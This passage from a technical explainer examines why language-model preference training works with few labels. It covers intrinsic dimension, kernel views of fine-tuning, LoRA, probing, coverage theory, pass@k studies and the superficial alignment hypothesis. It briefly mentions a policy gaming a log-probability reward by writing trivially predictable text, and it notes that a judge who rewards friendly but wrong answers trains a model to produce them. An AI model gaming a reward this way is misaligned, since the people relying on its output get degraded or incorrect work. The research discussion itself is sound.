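Pre-training seems to produce these low numbers. Aghajanyan and colleagues pre-trained a RoBERTa-Base from random weights and measured d₉₀ on six tasks after every 10,000 updates. d₉₀ fell steadily, although the model never saw the tasks during pre-training. They couldn't measure it for some tasks at the earliest checkpoints, in some cases because fine-tuning did no better than always guessing the most common answer. They interpret d₉₀ as the length of the shortest description of a task, given the pre-trained model.

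They also derived a bound on the error on new examples:

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + O(√(d/m))

where m is the number of labelled examples. For RoBERTa-Large, √(d/m) is about 0.24 on MRPC and 0.05 on QQP. Like the regression bound, this one doesn't depend on the total number of weights. But the O() hides a factor for the precision of each stored number. With 32-bit numbers, including that factor raises 0.24 to about 1.1 and 0.05 to about 0.2. An error rate can't exceed 1, so for MRPC, the task closer in size to a small preference dataset, the bound guarantees nothing.

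It also applies only to models trained inside the subspace. Aghajanyan and colleagues say nobody had yet shown that ordinary fine-tuning stays in such a space, though they think their experiments suggest it does. They established that good solutions exist close to the pre-trained weights in a few hundred dimensions. This is consistent with ordinary fine-tuning finding those solutions from few labels, but doesn't prove that it does.

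The 90% standard is also lenient for preferences. If full fine-tuning produced a reward model that predicted 70% of choices correctly, a subspace model would meet the standard at 63%, only 13 points better than guessing. And the tasks in the experiments have fairly clear right answers, so the figures may not carry over to labels that people often disagree about.

### When fine-tuning behaves like a fixed kernel

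Another explanation keeps all the weights but argues that they move too little to change what the network represents. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, describe each input by its gradient, which lists how much the output would change if each weight moved slightly. They define the similarity of two inputs as the inner product of their gradients:

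K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The neural tangent kernel, K, measures how similar two inputs are by comparing the gradients of the model's output on each. Fine-tuning reduces to a regression with K fixed if the output changes almost linearly with the weights and the gradients stay close to their values before fine-tuning. Each labelled example then affects the predictions for new inputs according to how similar they are to it. The earlier regression argument therefore applies, with gradients as the features. Although there is one feature per weight, the fit depends only on similarities between examples, so a few labels can be enough if pre-training has already made inputs with the same label similar.

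Malladi and colleagues tested this on 14 language tasks with RoBERTa-base and only 16 or 64 examples per class. On 12 tasks, regression with the kernel reached at least 90% of the performance of fine-tuning. On 8 of those 12, fine-tuning also consistently met both conditions. With 16 examples per class, the kernel scored 88.3% on the sentiment task SST-2, compared with 89.0% for fine-tuning. On TREC, which involves sorting questions by type, the kernel scored 56.0%, compared with 80.3% for fine-tuning. The count of 8 is approximate because the researchers chose the thresholds for meeting the conditions by hand. They counted the change as linear if a linear approximation recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

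The result depends on the prompt. For sentiment, the researchers added a phrase with a blank in it and had the model fill in "great" or "terrible", which is close to what RoBERTa did in pre-training. Their theorem requires that a wide enough pre-trained network could already solve the task in this form. In several tasks where the kernel did badly, the prompt was unnatural, such as the single colon used for TREC. When they replaced the prompt with a new classification layer, the kernel fell up to 16 points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap had been 3 points.

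A reward model has such a new layer, with random weights, and Malladi and colleagues state that this violates the condition of their theorem. DPO adds no new layer, but it doesn't meet the condition either. The policy and the reference are identical at the start of training, so the implied reward gap is zero and the predicted preference is 50% for every pair, however good the base model is.

Reward training could still behave like a kernel without meeting the theorem's condition. Ziegler and colleagues trained on 5,000 labels in batches of 8, or 625 updates, with a learning rate of 0.0000177. Their optimiser, Adam, typically moves a weight by at most about the learning rate per update, so few weights could have moved by more than about 0.01. But small movements in hundreds of millions of weights can add up to a large change in the output. To settle the question, someone would have to measure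 a reward model's gradients before and after training on preferences.

### What low-rank adapters show

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a large model by freezing each pre-trained weight matrix and training a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A. In GPT-2, a 1,280 by 1,280 matrix has about 1.6 million weights. A rank-8 correction to it has 20,480, because B is 1,280 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,280. LoRA often performs about as well as full fine-tuning, so a good solution usually exists within this restricted set of changes.

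This is weaker evidence than it seems. A rank-8 correction to two such matrices in each of GPT-2's 36 layers would have about 1.5 million trainable weights, or roughly 300 for each of 5,000 labels. Based on parameter count alone, we would still expect severe overfitting, so LoRA's success needs explaining too. Its success also doesn't show that full fine-tuning makes only low-rank changes.

The kernel view offers an explanation for LoRA's success. At the start of training, the gradient with respect to LoRA's small matrices is a random projection of the full gradient, and such a projection roughly preserves inner products if it has enough dimensions. Malladi and colleagues used this to prove that LoRA with a high enough rank leaves the kernel almost unchanged. They add that this explains LoRA's success only where full fine-tuning already behaves like a kernel method, so their proof doesn't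 settle whether the explanation holds for reward models.

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) compared a LoRA classifier with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a frozen model's internal features. Both used the same 500 labelled pairs and a version of Qwen 3 with 600 million parameters. The probe was more accurate on HH-RLHF (57.7% compared with 56.5%) and UltraFeedback (62.1% compared with 57.2%), but LoRA was much more accurate on Nectar (85.5% compared with 75.3%). Even with 500 labels, the many extra trainable weights didn't ruin the LoRA classifier, and on Nectar, adjusting the network captured much that the linear probe missed.

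### Evidence that the features come first

All these explanations assume that pre-training produces something that preferences can use. An early sign came in 2017, when Alec Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative, though the network had received no sentiment labels. When discussing how little data their style tasks needed, Ziegler and colleagues mention the result that such models can learn to classify sentiment from very few labels.

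If a single feature already captures what people prefer, the labels are needed only to identify it. Identifying one feature among 1,280 takes about 10 bits of information, which a few dozen labels could supply even if one in six is wrong. But product reviews are a favourable case. Whether a reviewer liked the product affects nearly every word that follows, so representing this helps a network predict the text. There is no similar reason to expect a single feature to represent whether a summary is accurate.

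*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) looks for preferences directly by fitting the logistic regression described above to the difference between chosen and rejected answers at each layer of a model. Galatolo and Beloucif trained these linear probes on models from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, before and after preference training. The probes were about as accurate before preference training as after it, and worked best in the middle and later layers. Accuracy peaked above 75% on Nectar and levelled off at around 60% on HH-RLHF.

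The pre-trained models might have seen these datasets and memorised the answers. To check, Galatolo and Beloucif used Llama 2, which came out in July 2023, four months before Nectar. The probe still reached 78.3%. This rules out memorised labels, but the probe could still be relying on superficial features such as length. Nectar's rankings come from GPT-4 rather than people, so the weaker HH-RLHF result is the better guide to human preferences.

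Annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time on HH-RLHF. Under the same rough assumptions that turned InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement into 84% accuracy, a perfect predictor would match about 75% of the labels. Galatolo and Beloucif argue from the 63% agreement that 60% is close to the best achievable score, but the linear model that scored 66% on this dataset had already passed their supposed limit. The probes therefore captured a real but modest part of what people prefer.

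*Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on the internal representations of general models, including OLMo, Llama and Mistral, can also recover other kinds of reward signals.

### Reading a reward from the base model's probabilities

Some researchers extract a reward from language models without training on preferences. They can do this because the DPO equation treats the log-ratio of two models' probabilities as a reward. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) applied the equation to pairs of existing models. They calculated the reward that would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model, weighting each word by its average probability under the two so that very rare words wouldn't dominate. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", this reward was higher for "Freedom" than for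 "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models they tried.

The models in those pairings were instruction-tuned, but the purely pre-trained versions showed a similar split. Gemma gave relatively more probability to words about relationships, and Llama to words about individual achievement. Reward models built on Gemma and Llama differed in the same way, even when trained on identical preference data. Base models therefore supply a starting preference as well as features, and that preference may not match the labelers'.

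There is also a theoretical claim that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a general reward model. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the proof treats the model's raw output scores as estimates of long-term reward and works backwards to the reward that would produce them. It assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal expert demonstrations. Web text doesn't, so the reward recovered from an ordinary base model reflects how typical an answer is more than how good it is.

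This is a problem when a policy trains on such a reward. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) examines the simplest version, which rewards each token by its log-probability under a model fine-tuned on good examples. The policy can raise this reward by always choosing the most predictable word, which leads to trivial text. The paper proposes comparing that model with a more general one, so that words likely under both receive less reward.

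Galatolo and Beloucif also tested whether instruction-tuned models could label preference pairs themselves when given a rubric. The 600-million-parameter Qwen 3 scored 49.8% on Nectar, no better than guessing, while a probe trained on 500 labels reached 75.3% using features from a model of the same size. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 89.9% on Nectar but only 47.2% on HH-RLHF, where probes trained on 500 labels reached between 57% and 62%.

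## Why does the policy need so little feedback to change its behaviour?

A base model already gives good answers some of the time, so preference training mostly has to make them more frequent. The best possible policy under the KL-penalised objective is the starting model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. A few thousand labels would therefore achieve almost nothing if the starting model hardly ever gave a good answer.

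### The best policy is a reweighted base model

For a single prompt x, the policy maximises its average reward minus the KL penalty,

Σ π(y|x) [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))]

where the sum runs over every possible answer y. Because r equals β log exp(r/β), we can move the reward inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x) / [ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)])

The products ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) don't generally add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by their sum, Z(x), gives a proper distribution, π*, and turns the objective into

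β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*)

The policy can't change the first term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π* itself:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the exact solution to reward maximisation with a KL penalty. In that solution, each answer's probability is its probability under the starting model multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. An answer that the starting model never gives therefore stays at zero probability, however high its reward.

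Suppose every answer is either good or bad, and the reward gap between the two, divided by β, is 4. Training to the optimum then multiplies the odds of a good answer by exp(4), or about 55. If the base model gives good answers 5% of the time, the odds rise from 0.053 to 2.87, and good answers make up about 74% of the new policy's output. If the base model gives good answers one time in a million, the same reward raises their share to only about 0.005%.

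A larger reward gap or a smaller β would help the second model, which would also reach 74% if the gap divided by β were about 15. But the factor would then be almost 3 million, and it would apply equally to any bad answer that the reward model mistakenly scored as good.

Ziegler and colleagues held the KL divergence at about 8 nats (units of the natural logarithm) in some experiments where a classifier replaced the human. A policy that gives only a fraction f of the starting model's answers, in their original proportions, has a divergence of log(1/f). A divergence of 8 nats is therefore enough for the policy to give only the best 1 in 3,000 of those answers. They also estimated the highest achievable reward at each level of divergence, and found that moving further from the starting model increased the reward but made the text less natural.

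People can notice a much smaller change than that. If judgements were perfectly consistent, the best of N samples from a model would beat another sample from it N/(N + 1) of the time. On sentiment, people preferred the tuned model 88% of the time, which is what we would expect from choosing the best of about seven GPT-2 continuations. Disagreements between labelers hide some of the improvement, so the real change was probably larger. But tuning could still have produced it by favouring continuations that GPT-2 already wrote fairly often.

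### A comparison needs a good answer in it

The example so far assumes that the reward model can already distinguish good answers from bad ones. It has to learn this from labels, and in the two-class example a label helps only if the pair contains one good answer and one bad one. If the starting model gives good answers with probability p, a random pair contains one of each with probability 2p(1 − p).

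| Good answers from the starting model | Good answers at the optimum | Mixed pairs | Mixed pairs expected in 5,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 9.5% | 475 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 0.2% | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 0.005% | 0.0002% | 0.01 |

In the last row, people would have to label about 500,000 pairs to see one good answer next to a bad one, which would cost $50,000 at ten cents a label. Choosing from four answers instead of two raises the chance of a set with both good and bad answers to 18.5% in the first row, but only to four in a million in the last.

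The table is too pessimistic because real answers range in quality from bad to good. A comparison between two bad summaries can still show which is better, and if people keep labelling the policy's new answers, a small improvement in the policy will give them better pairs to compare. This is why the simulated robots of 2017 could start from random weights. One random movement usually carries the robot slightly further than another, and a person can see the difference.

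A randomly initialised language policy offers almost nothing of this kind to build on. It gives each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens roughly the same chance. Even if 1,000 of them were acceptable at each position in a 24-token continuation, which is a generous assumption, the chance of an acceptable continuation would be (1,000/50,257)^24, or about 1 in 10^41. People might prefer random text that contained "smiled", and the policy could learn to repeat the word, but no realistic number of comparisons would teach it to write a sentence. This is a calculation rather than an experiment, but the probability is so small that changing the assumptions would hardly affect the conclusion.

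### How pre-training supplies coverage

Researchers use the word coverage for how much probability the starting model already gives to the answers people would prefer. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure it with a coverage profile. For a target policy π and a number N, the profile is

Cov_N = probability, over answers y drawn from π, that π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ≥ N

The profile at N is the share of the target's answers that the starting model gives at least N times less often than the target does, so lower is better. Suppose the target always gives good answers, in the same proportions as the starting model does. If the starting model gives good answers 5% of the time, the ratio is 20 for every answer, so the profile is 1 for N up to 20 and 0 beyond that. If it gives them one time in a million, the profile stays at 1 until N passes a million.

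Chen and colleagues show that this quantity governs best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Up to constant factors, the method falls short of the target by Cov_N. They then ask why next-token prediction, which never aims at coverage, should produce it. Their main theorem covers the model that fits n training examples best. For N of at least 8, with probability at least 1 − δ,

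Cov_N ≲ (1/log N) · min over ε of [log M(ε)/n + ε] + [log M(c log N) + log(1/δ)]/n

Here the target is the distribution that produced the training text, c is a constant, and ≲ means "at most, up to another constant factor". M(ε) is the number of models needed to approximate every model in the family to within ε in log-probability, so it measures how rich the family is. The n examples are unlabelled text, so the result describes how cheap data improves coverage. For a simple family with d parameters, the right-hand side falls roughly as d/n.

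The length of the answers doesn't appear explicitly in the bound. The usual measure of pre-training, the total prediction error over a whole answer, generally grows with length and can be infinite even when coverage is good. For example, if a rare answer never occurs in the training text, the best-fitting model may give it zero probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite. But an answer that never occurred in n examples probably makes up no more than about 1/n of the distribution, so coverage fails on only that small part.

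The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- the model family contains the distribution that produced the text;
- that distribution gives good answers with reasonable probability;
- prompts come from the same distribution in pre-training and in the training that follows it.

The second assumption matters most for preference labels, because it leaves open whether the corpus contains the behaviour people want. The theorem also describes an exact best fit. For plain stochastic gradient descent on a simplified linear model, Chen and colleagues prove that coverage can get worse with length and that rescaling the gradients fixes this. On a graph-reasoning task, they found that coverage sometimes worsened during training while the KL divergence kept improving. Their proof that coverage is necessary applies to best-of-N sampling, and they say the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning are still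 unknown.

Other theoretical work suggests a similar dependence on the starting model. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* concludes that reinforcement learning improves steadily with more data, provided that the tasks are not too hard for the model to learn from. Huang, Li and colleagues show in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* that, under a KL penalty, a policy's shortfall from the optimum indicates how well the policy covers the optimum. The derivation above contains a simple version of this link. Any policy's shortfall on the objective is exactly β KL(π, π*), so a policy that scores nearly as well as π* must be close to it.

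### Poor coverage can cost computing instead of labels

The pair counts in the table assume that people label whatever the policy happens to produce. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, asked whether a cleverer procedure could avoid that cost. They count two things separately, the number of answers that receive feedback and the number of samples drawn from the model. Their measure of coverage is the largest ratio between the best policy's probability for an answer and the starting model's:

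C_cov = max over x and y of π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x)

In the worked example, C_cov is about 15 when good answers start at 5%, but about 740,000 when they start at one in a million and the reward is strong enough to raise them to 74%.

Like Zhu and colleagues, they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, but they also allow an added constant that can differ between prompts. Their feedback is a numerical reward, though they say the algorithms extend readily to preferences. Under these conditions, earlier work had shown that online DPO, a standard method that collects labels on its own samples, can need a number of labels that grows with C_cov. A method that seeks out informative answers can avoid this, but nobody knew how to run one efficiently.

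Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm needs good coverage to use little computation, but not to use few labels. In the worst case, any algorithm must either get feedback on at least an eighth of all possible answers or draw a number of samples that grows with C_cov, up to a ceiling set by β and d. The proof uses a case with a single good answer that the base model rarely gives. The learner has to keep sampling until that answer appears or search through an exponentially large set of parameters.

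Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to this limit. It first draws many pairs from the base model and requests feedback only when the features of a pair differ in a direction that earlier labelled pairs haven't covered. In d dimensions it soon runs out of new directions, so the number of labels stays bounded however many samples it draws. It then fits a reward, reweights the base model's samples accordingly, and gets feedback on the results. To come within ε of the best policy, the number of labels it needs is roughly

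(R²/β) · d² / min(ε, β)

where R is the range of the rewards, and constants and logarithms are left out. C_cov appears only in the number of samples.

This doesn't explain why 5,000 labels were enough in 2019. With GPT-2's 1,280 features, R at 1, and β and ε both at 0.1, the formula gives about 160 million labels. It is a worst-case guarantee, more useful for showing which requirements depend on the base model than for predicting a label count. In practice, methods that only label what the policy writes still need more labels when coverage is poor, and the theory suggests that extra sampling could replace many of those additional labels.

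Working one token at a time could also reduce the sampling. If the best policy makes each right token at most twice as likely as the base model does, the ratio for a whole 24-token answer can reach 2^24, or about 17 million. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm, for which the amount of sampling depends on the ratio for a single token. It requires the best policy to have the same simple token-by-token form as the model, which the linear reward doesn't guarantee.

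### Answers that the labels never compare

Even when a base model often gives good answers, the labelled pairs leave out most possible answers. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) studies how this affects RLHF and DPO when both learn from the same fixed set of labels. Of the two, only RLHF samples new answers during training.

Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B half the time each and never gives C, and people like A and B equally. The best policy is then the starting model itself. But a policy that gives A and B 45% of the time each and C the remaining 10% has the same DPO loss, because the loss depends only on how the probabilities of A and B have changed relative to each other, so the labels don't prevent the policy from giving C. RLHF would sample C during training, and its KL penalty would rule C out.

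Song and colleagues generalise this. They assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model with bounded rewards, and that the learned reward has a mean squared error of at most ε on answers from the starting model ρ. For DPO, the guaranteed gap from the best policy is proportional to C_glo √ε, where C_glo is the largest ratio π(y|x)/ρ(y|x) that any policy π could have. If C_glo is infinite, they prove that a DPO policy can meet the accuracy condition and still do arbitrarily badly on the KL-penalised objective. For RLHF, if the reward model's scores are at most R′ in absolute value, the policy stays within a KL divergence of 2R′/β of the starting model, so the ratio only has to be bounded for policies within that range.

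For language, C_glo is enormous whatever the base model. There are more than 10^112 possible 24-token continuations, so at least one of them has a probability below 1 in 10^112. Yet DPO often works well. The theorem shows that a bad policy can fit the labels, but it doesn't show that training will find one. Song and colleagues also show how a network that generalises from shared features can move towards good answers that appear in no labelled pair. The RLHF bound can also be loose, because even a policy with a small KL divergence may make a few rare answers vastly more likely.

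HyPO is a hybrid method that trains the policy on the DPO loss and also uses unlabelled answers sampled from the policy to penalise its drift from the starting model. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5%, judged by GPT-4, compared with 44.4% for DPO. Its KL divergence from the starting model was also lower, at 49 compared with 69. HyPO needed no extra preference labels to improve on DPO, although its win rate was still lower than PPO's.

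### Can training go beyond what the base model samples?

If training only changes how likely the model is to give answers it could already produce, the base model might limit what any amount of feedback can achieve. The main evidence on this comes from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and training needs no human labels. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this kind of training using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

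The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt at each problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, the base models could also solve almost every problem that their trained versions could.

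Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's correct answers. Yue and colleagues read its correct attempts at the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. There is less evidence that the trained models' reasoning was already typical of the base model, because that analysis used only two problems.

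The reweighting formula does not predict the loss at high k. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the optimal policy π* raises the chance of a correct answer on every problem that the base model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. It should therefore do at least as well as the base model for any number of attempts, so real training must fall short of π*. One likely reason is that training reinforces only the answers it samples. With eight attempts per problem, a correct answer that the model gives 1% of the time appears in only about 8% of batches, while updates from other problems keep changing the model. In the experiments, adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

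How far the base model limits training also depends on what counts as a new ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would solve any problem given an astronomical number of attempts, so their claim concerns realistic numbers, up to about a thousand. An answer that went from one in a million attempts to half of them would look new by that standard, and under the formula, training can produce that change when the reward gap divided by β is about 14. But the model first has to find the answer. Checking a million attempts with a program requires only computing, whereas human labelers could not read them all.

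Training in stages could make the search easier. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can take models beyond the base model. This is compatible with the formula, because practice on easier problems could make the steps needed for a harder problem more likely, until the full solution appears in ordinary samples. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for longer would eventually overtake the base model. Their mathematics experiments used models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and the training methods of early 2025, so the results can't answer that question for larger models or much longer training.

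The same team found that distillation, which trains a model on worked answers from a stronger one, raised pass@k well above the base model's at every k they tested. Worked answers can do this because the model doesn't have to find good answers by itself. When a base model almost never produces the behaviour people want, a developer can therefore supply some examples of it first and collect comparisons once good answers begin to appear.

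## Does fine-tuning only bring out what pre-training has already taught?

A pre-trained model often needs very little extra information to do well at a task, sometimes only a few hundred bytes, so most of what it uses must already be in its weights. But its performance can keep improving over thousands more examples. People who disagree about whether fine-tuning teaches anything new are often each focusing on just one of these two facts. Most of their evidence comes from training on example answers or on answers that are checked automatically, and only some of it applies to preference labels.

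### A thousand example answers

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training mainly teaches it which formats to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis and reasoned that, if it is true, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to tune a pre-trained model.

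"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens. Of these examples, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, the researchers wrote 200, and the last 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts were deliberately varied, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. The resulting model, also called LIMA, had no preference training.

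Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, Claude's 46%, Bard's 58%, and 65% for DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. These figures include ties, so workers preferred GPT-4's answer the other 57% of the time. LIMA and DaVinci003 also started from different base models, so the comparison can't show that 1,000 examples did more than RLHF. But workers tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of a model that started from the same LLaMA and was trained on 52,000 automatically generated examples.

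Zhou and colleagues also found that, with a 7-billion-parameter model, using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples didn't raise ChatGPT's grades for helpfulness, whereas filtering the examples for quality raised the grades by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding just 30 conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in ten test conversations from 45.2% to 76.1% and cut failures from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. The test was small, but 30 examples seem too few to teach a model to converse unless it had already learned most of what it needed in pre-training.

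*LIMA* doesn't say how good a model has to be to count as sufficiently tuned. A forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, criticises the paper for this and for its lack of benchmark results. For example, the LIMA model answered 80% of 30 sensitive prompts safely after training on 13 safety examples, which is impressive for so few examples but would be poor for a product with millions of users.

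### Prompting without changing the weights

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) replaces fine-tuning with a fixed prompt called URIAL. The 1,011-token prompt describes how an assistant should behave and gives three example questions with answers. The base model receives this prompt, followed by the user's question, and continues the text.

GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 ordinary instructions on five qualities, including helpfulness and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT graded the answers to 200 harmful requests for safety. The table gives the average grades out of 5.

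| Base model | Simple template | URIAL prompt | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral-7b | – | 4.63 | 4.44 (example answers) |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

The prompt did slightly better than fine-tuning on the two stronger base models and slightly worse on the weakest. These grades may overstate how well the prompt works, because Lin and colleagues modelled its three answers on ChatGPT's style, with numbered lists and friendly summaries, and OpenAI's models graded the results. The researchers also say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need fine-tuning.

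Their other experiment included a model trained with preference labels, Llama-2-chat, which is the RLHF version of Llama 2. They had it answer 1,000 instructions and checked how highly the base model ranked each token, given the question and the answer so far. The chat model's token was the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that the base model ranked lower mostly concerned style or caution, such as "However" and "sorry", while most of the factual content was in tokens that the base model ranked first.

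The remaining 7.8% comes to about 16 tokens in a 200-token answer, but even that few may change the answer substantially. If the chat model writes "cannot" where the base model would have started to answer, the base model is then given the beginning of a refusal, and its predictions match most of the rest. The percentages therefore understate how different the two models' own answers would be. They are better evidence that a base model can supply the content of an answer once it has been given a suitable opening.

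If three examples in a prompt are enough to get good answers from a base model, as in URIAL, the model can already write such answers in the right context. Preference training needs the base model to have this ability. However, we can't use the LIMA and URIAL results to work out how many preference labels a model needs, because both methods use example answers. An example answer gives the model every word of a good response, whereas a preference label only chooses between answers that some model has already written.

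### More examples keep helping on harder tasks

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the claim that a small number of examples is enough. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on sets of up to 10,000 examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Performance P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

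P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. Suppose b is 5 and a model scores 25% after 100 examples. It would then score about 40% after 1,000 examples and 63% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase multiplies the score by the same factor, so there is no point where the improvement stops, although the law must break down before the score reaches 100%.

In this case, the first 100 examples give 40% of the score that 10,000 give. This doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is right, because supporters can cite the early gain and critics can cite the later ones. The formula also gives a score of zero for zero examples, so it can't be used to estimate how much the first 100 examples improve on the base model, which is where the hypothesis predicts the largest effect.

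Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes into types to see what the extra examples improved. Formatting mistakes had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, but reasoning mistakes kept falling. Some of this improvement could come from the models doing more reliably what they could already do occasionally, rather than from learning new kinds of reasoning. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, base models solved many problems when given enough attempts.

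They also compared two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, one trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school math questions. The LIMA version got 14.7% of the test questions right, and the GSM8K version got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using the judging prompt from *LIMA*, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version only 0.24% of the time.

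This result casts doubt on the plateau that Zhou and colleagues found. The helpfulness grades that ChatGPT gave may have stopped rising because the model's style had stopped improving, even if its accuracy was still improving. The same problem can affect preference labels, since a judge who rewards friendly but wrong solutions would train the model to write more of them.

Fine-tuning can also add facts. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama 3's training data ended. They used these events to fine-tune both the base model and a version already trained on multi-step questions. They then asked questions that required a new fact plus one more step, such as naming the father of the artist with the most-streamed song of 2023. Accuracy rose from 12% to 37% for the base model and from 27% to 55% for the version trained on multi-step questions.

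They conclude that the practised model was better at absorbing new knowledge, but the two models gained almost the same amount, 25 and 28 points, and the practised one started ahead. The difference between the models was much clearer when they put the event in the prompt instead of training on it. The base model then reached 34% and the practised one 71%. Practice therefore seems to have helped the model use a fact more than store one.

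### Superficial or not, the ability may be latent

Lambert also rejects the hypothesis in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (2025), a post on his site Interconnects. He argues that results from small academic datasets are misleading, because a few thousand examples can change a model's style and raise its score on chat benchmarks, but those gains don't always carry over to harder abilities. His main counterexample is reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and raise its scores on a wide range of reasoning tests. He considers that change too large to call superficial.

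But he believes that most of these gains come from abilities the base model already had. He compares pre-training to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team brings to the start of the season, and later training to the improvements it makes during the year. He thinks reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can beat fine-tuning on millions of worked solutions because it reinforces methods the model had already learned. He accepts that fine-tuning can also teach new skills, but says it is hard to know whether a skill is new.

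So Lambert disagrees with Zhou and colleagues mainly about how important the changes are, and much less about where the ability comes from. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) draws a related distinction between raising the probability of behaviours a model can already reach and widening the set it can reach. Training on example answers and reinforcement learning can each do either. Good enough example answers can transmit behaviour the model would not have produced on its own, while reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for moving away from the base model may only amplify what was already there.

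### Measuring adaptation by the length of a program

Much of this argument is about undefined words such as "knowledge" and "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity measured in bits. They define a task T by its possible inputs, how often each occurs, and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of the task at a score δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches that score. If the program can also use a model's weights, θ, without counting their size, this becomes

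C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : average score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

The information that the model contains about the task is the complexity without the model minus the complexity with it:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

For instance, a program that solves 90% of school mathematics questions without any model would presumably be very long, since it would have to handle English, planning and arithmetic. With a good language model, the program might only need to contain a short prompt. In this framework, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that a pre-trained model makes a short program sufficient for many complex tasks.

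Nobody can compute the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs in three ways and measured their lengths:

- A prompt program stores instructions or examples and puts them in front of each question, as URIAL does.
- A data program stores training examples, fine-tunes the model on them when it runs, and then answers the questions.
- A weights program stores the result of fine-tuning, such as a LoRA adapter, and adds it to the model.

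Each corresponds to an earlier argument for the hypothesis, based on prompting, small datasets or small changes to the weights. Measuring them all in bits makes them comparable. A program's length includes its Python script but not standard software libraries.

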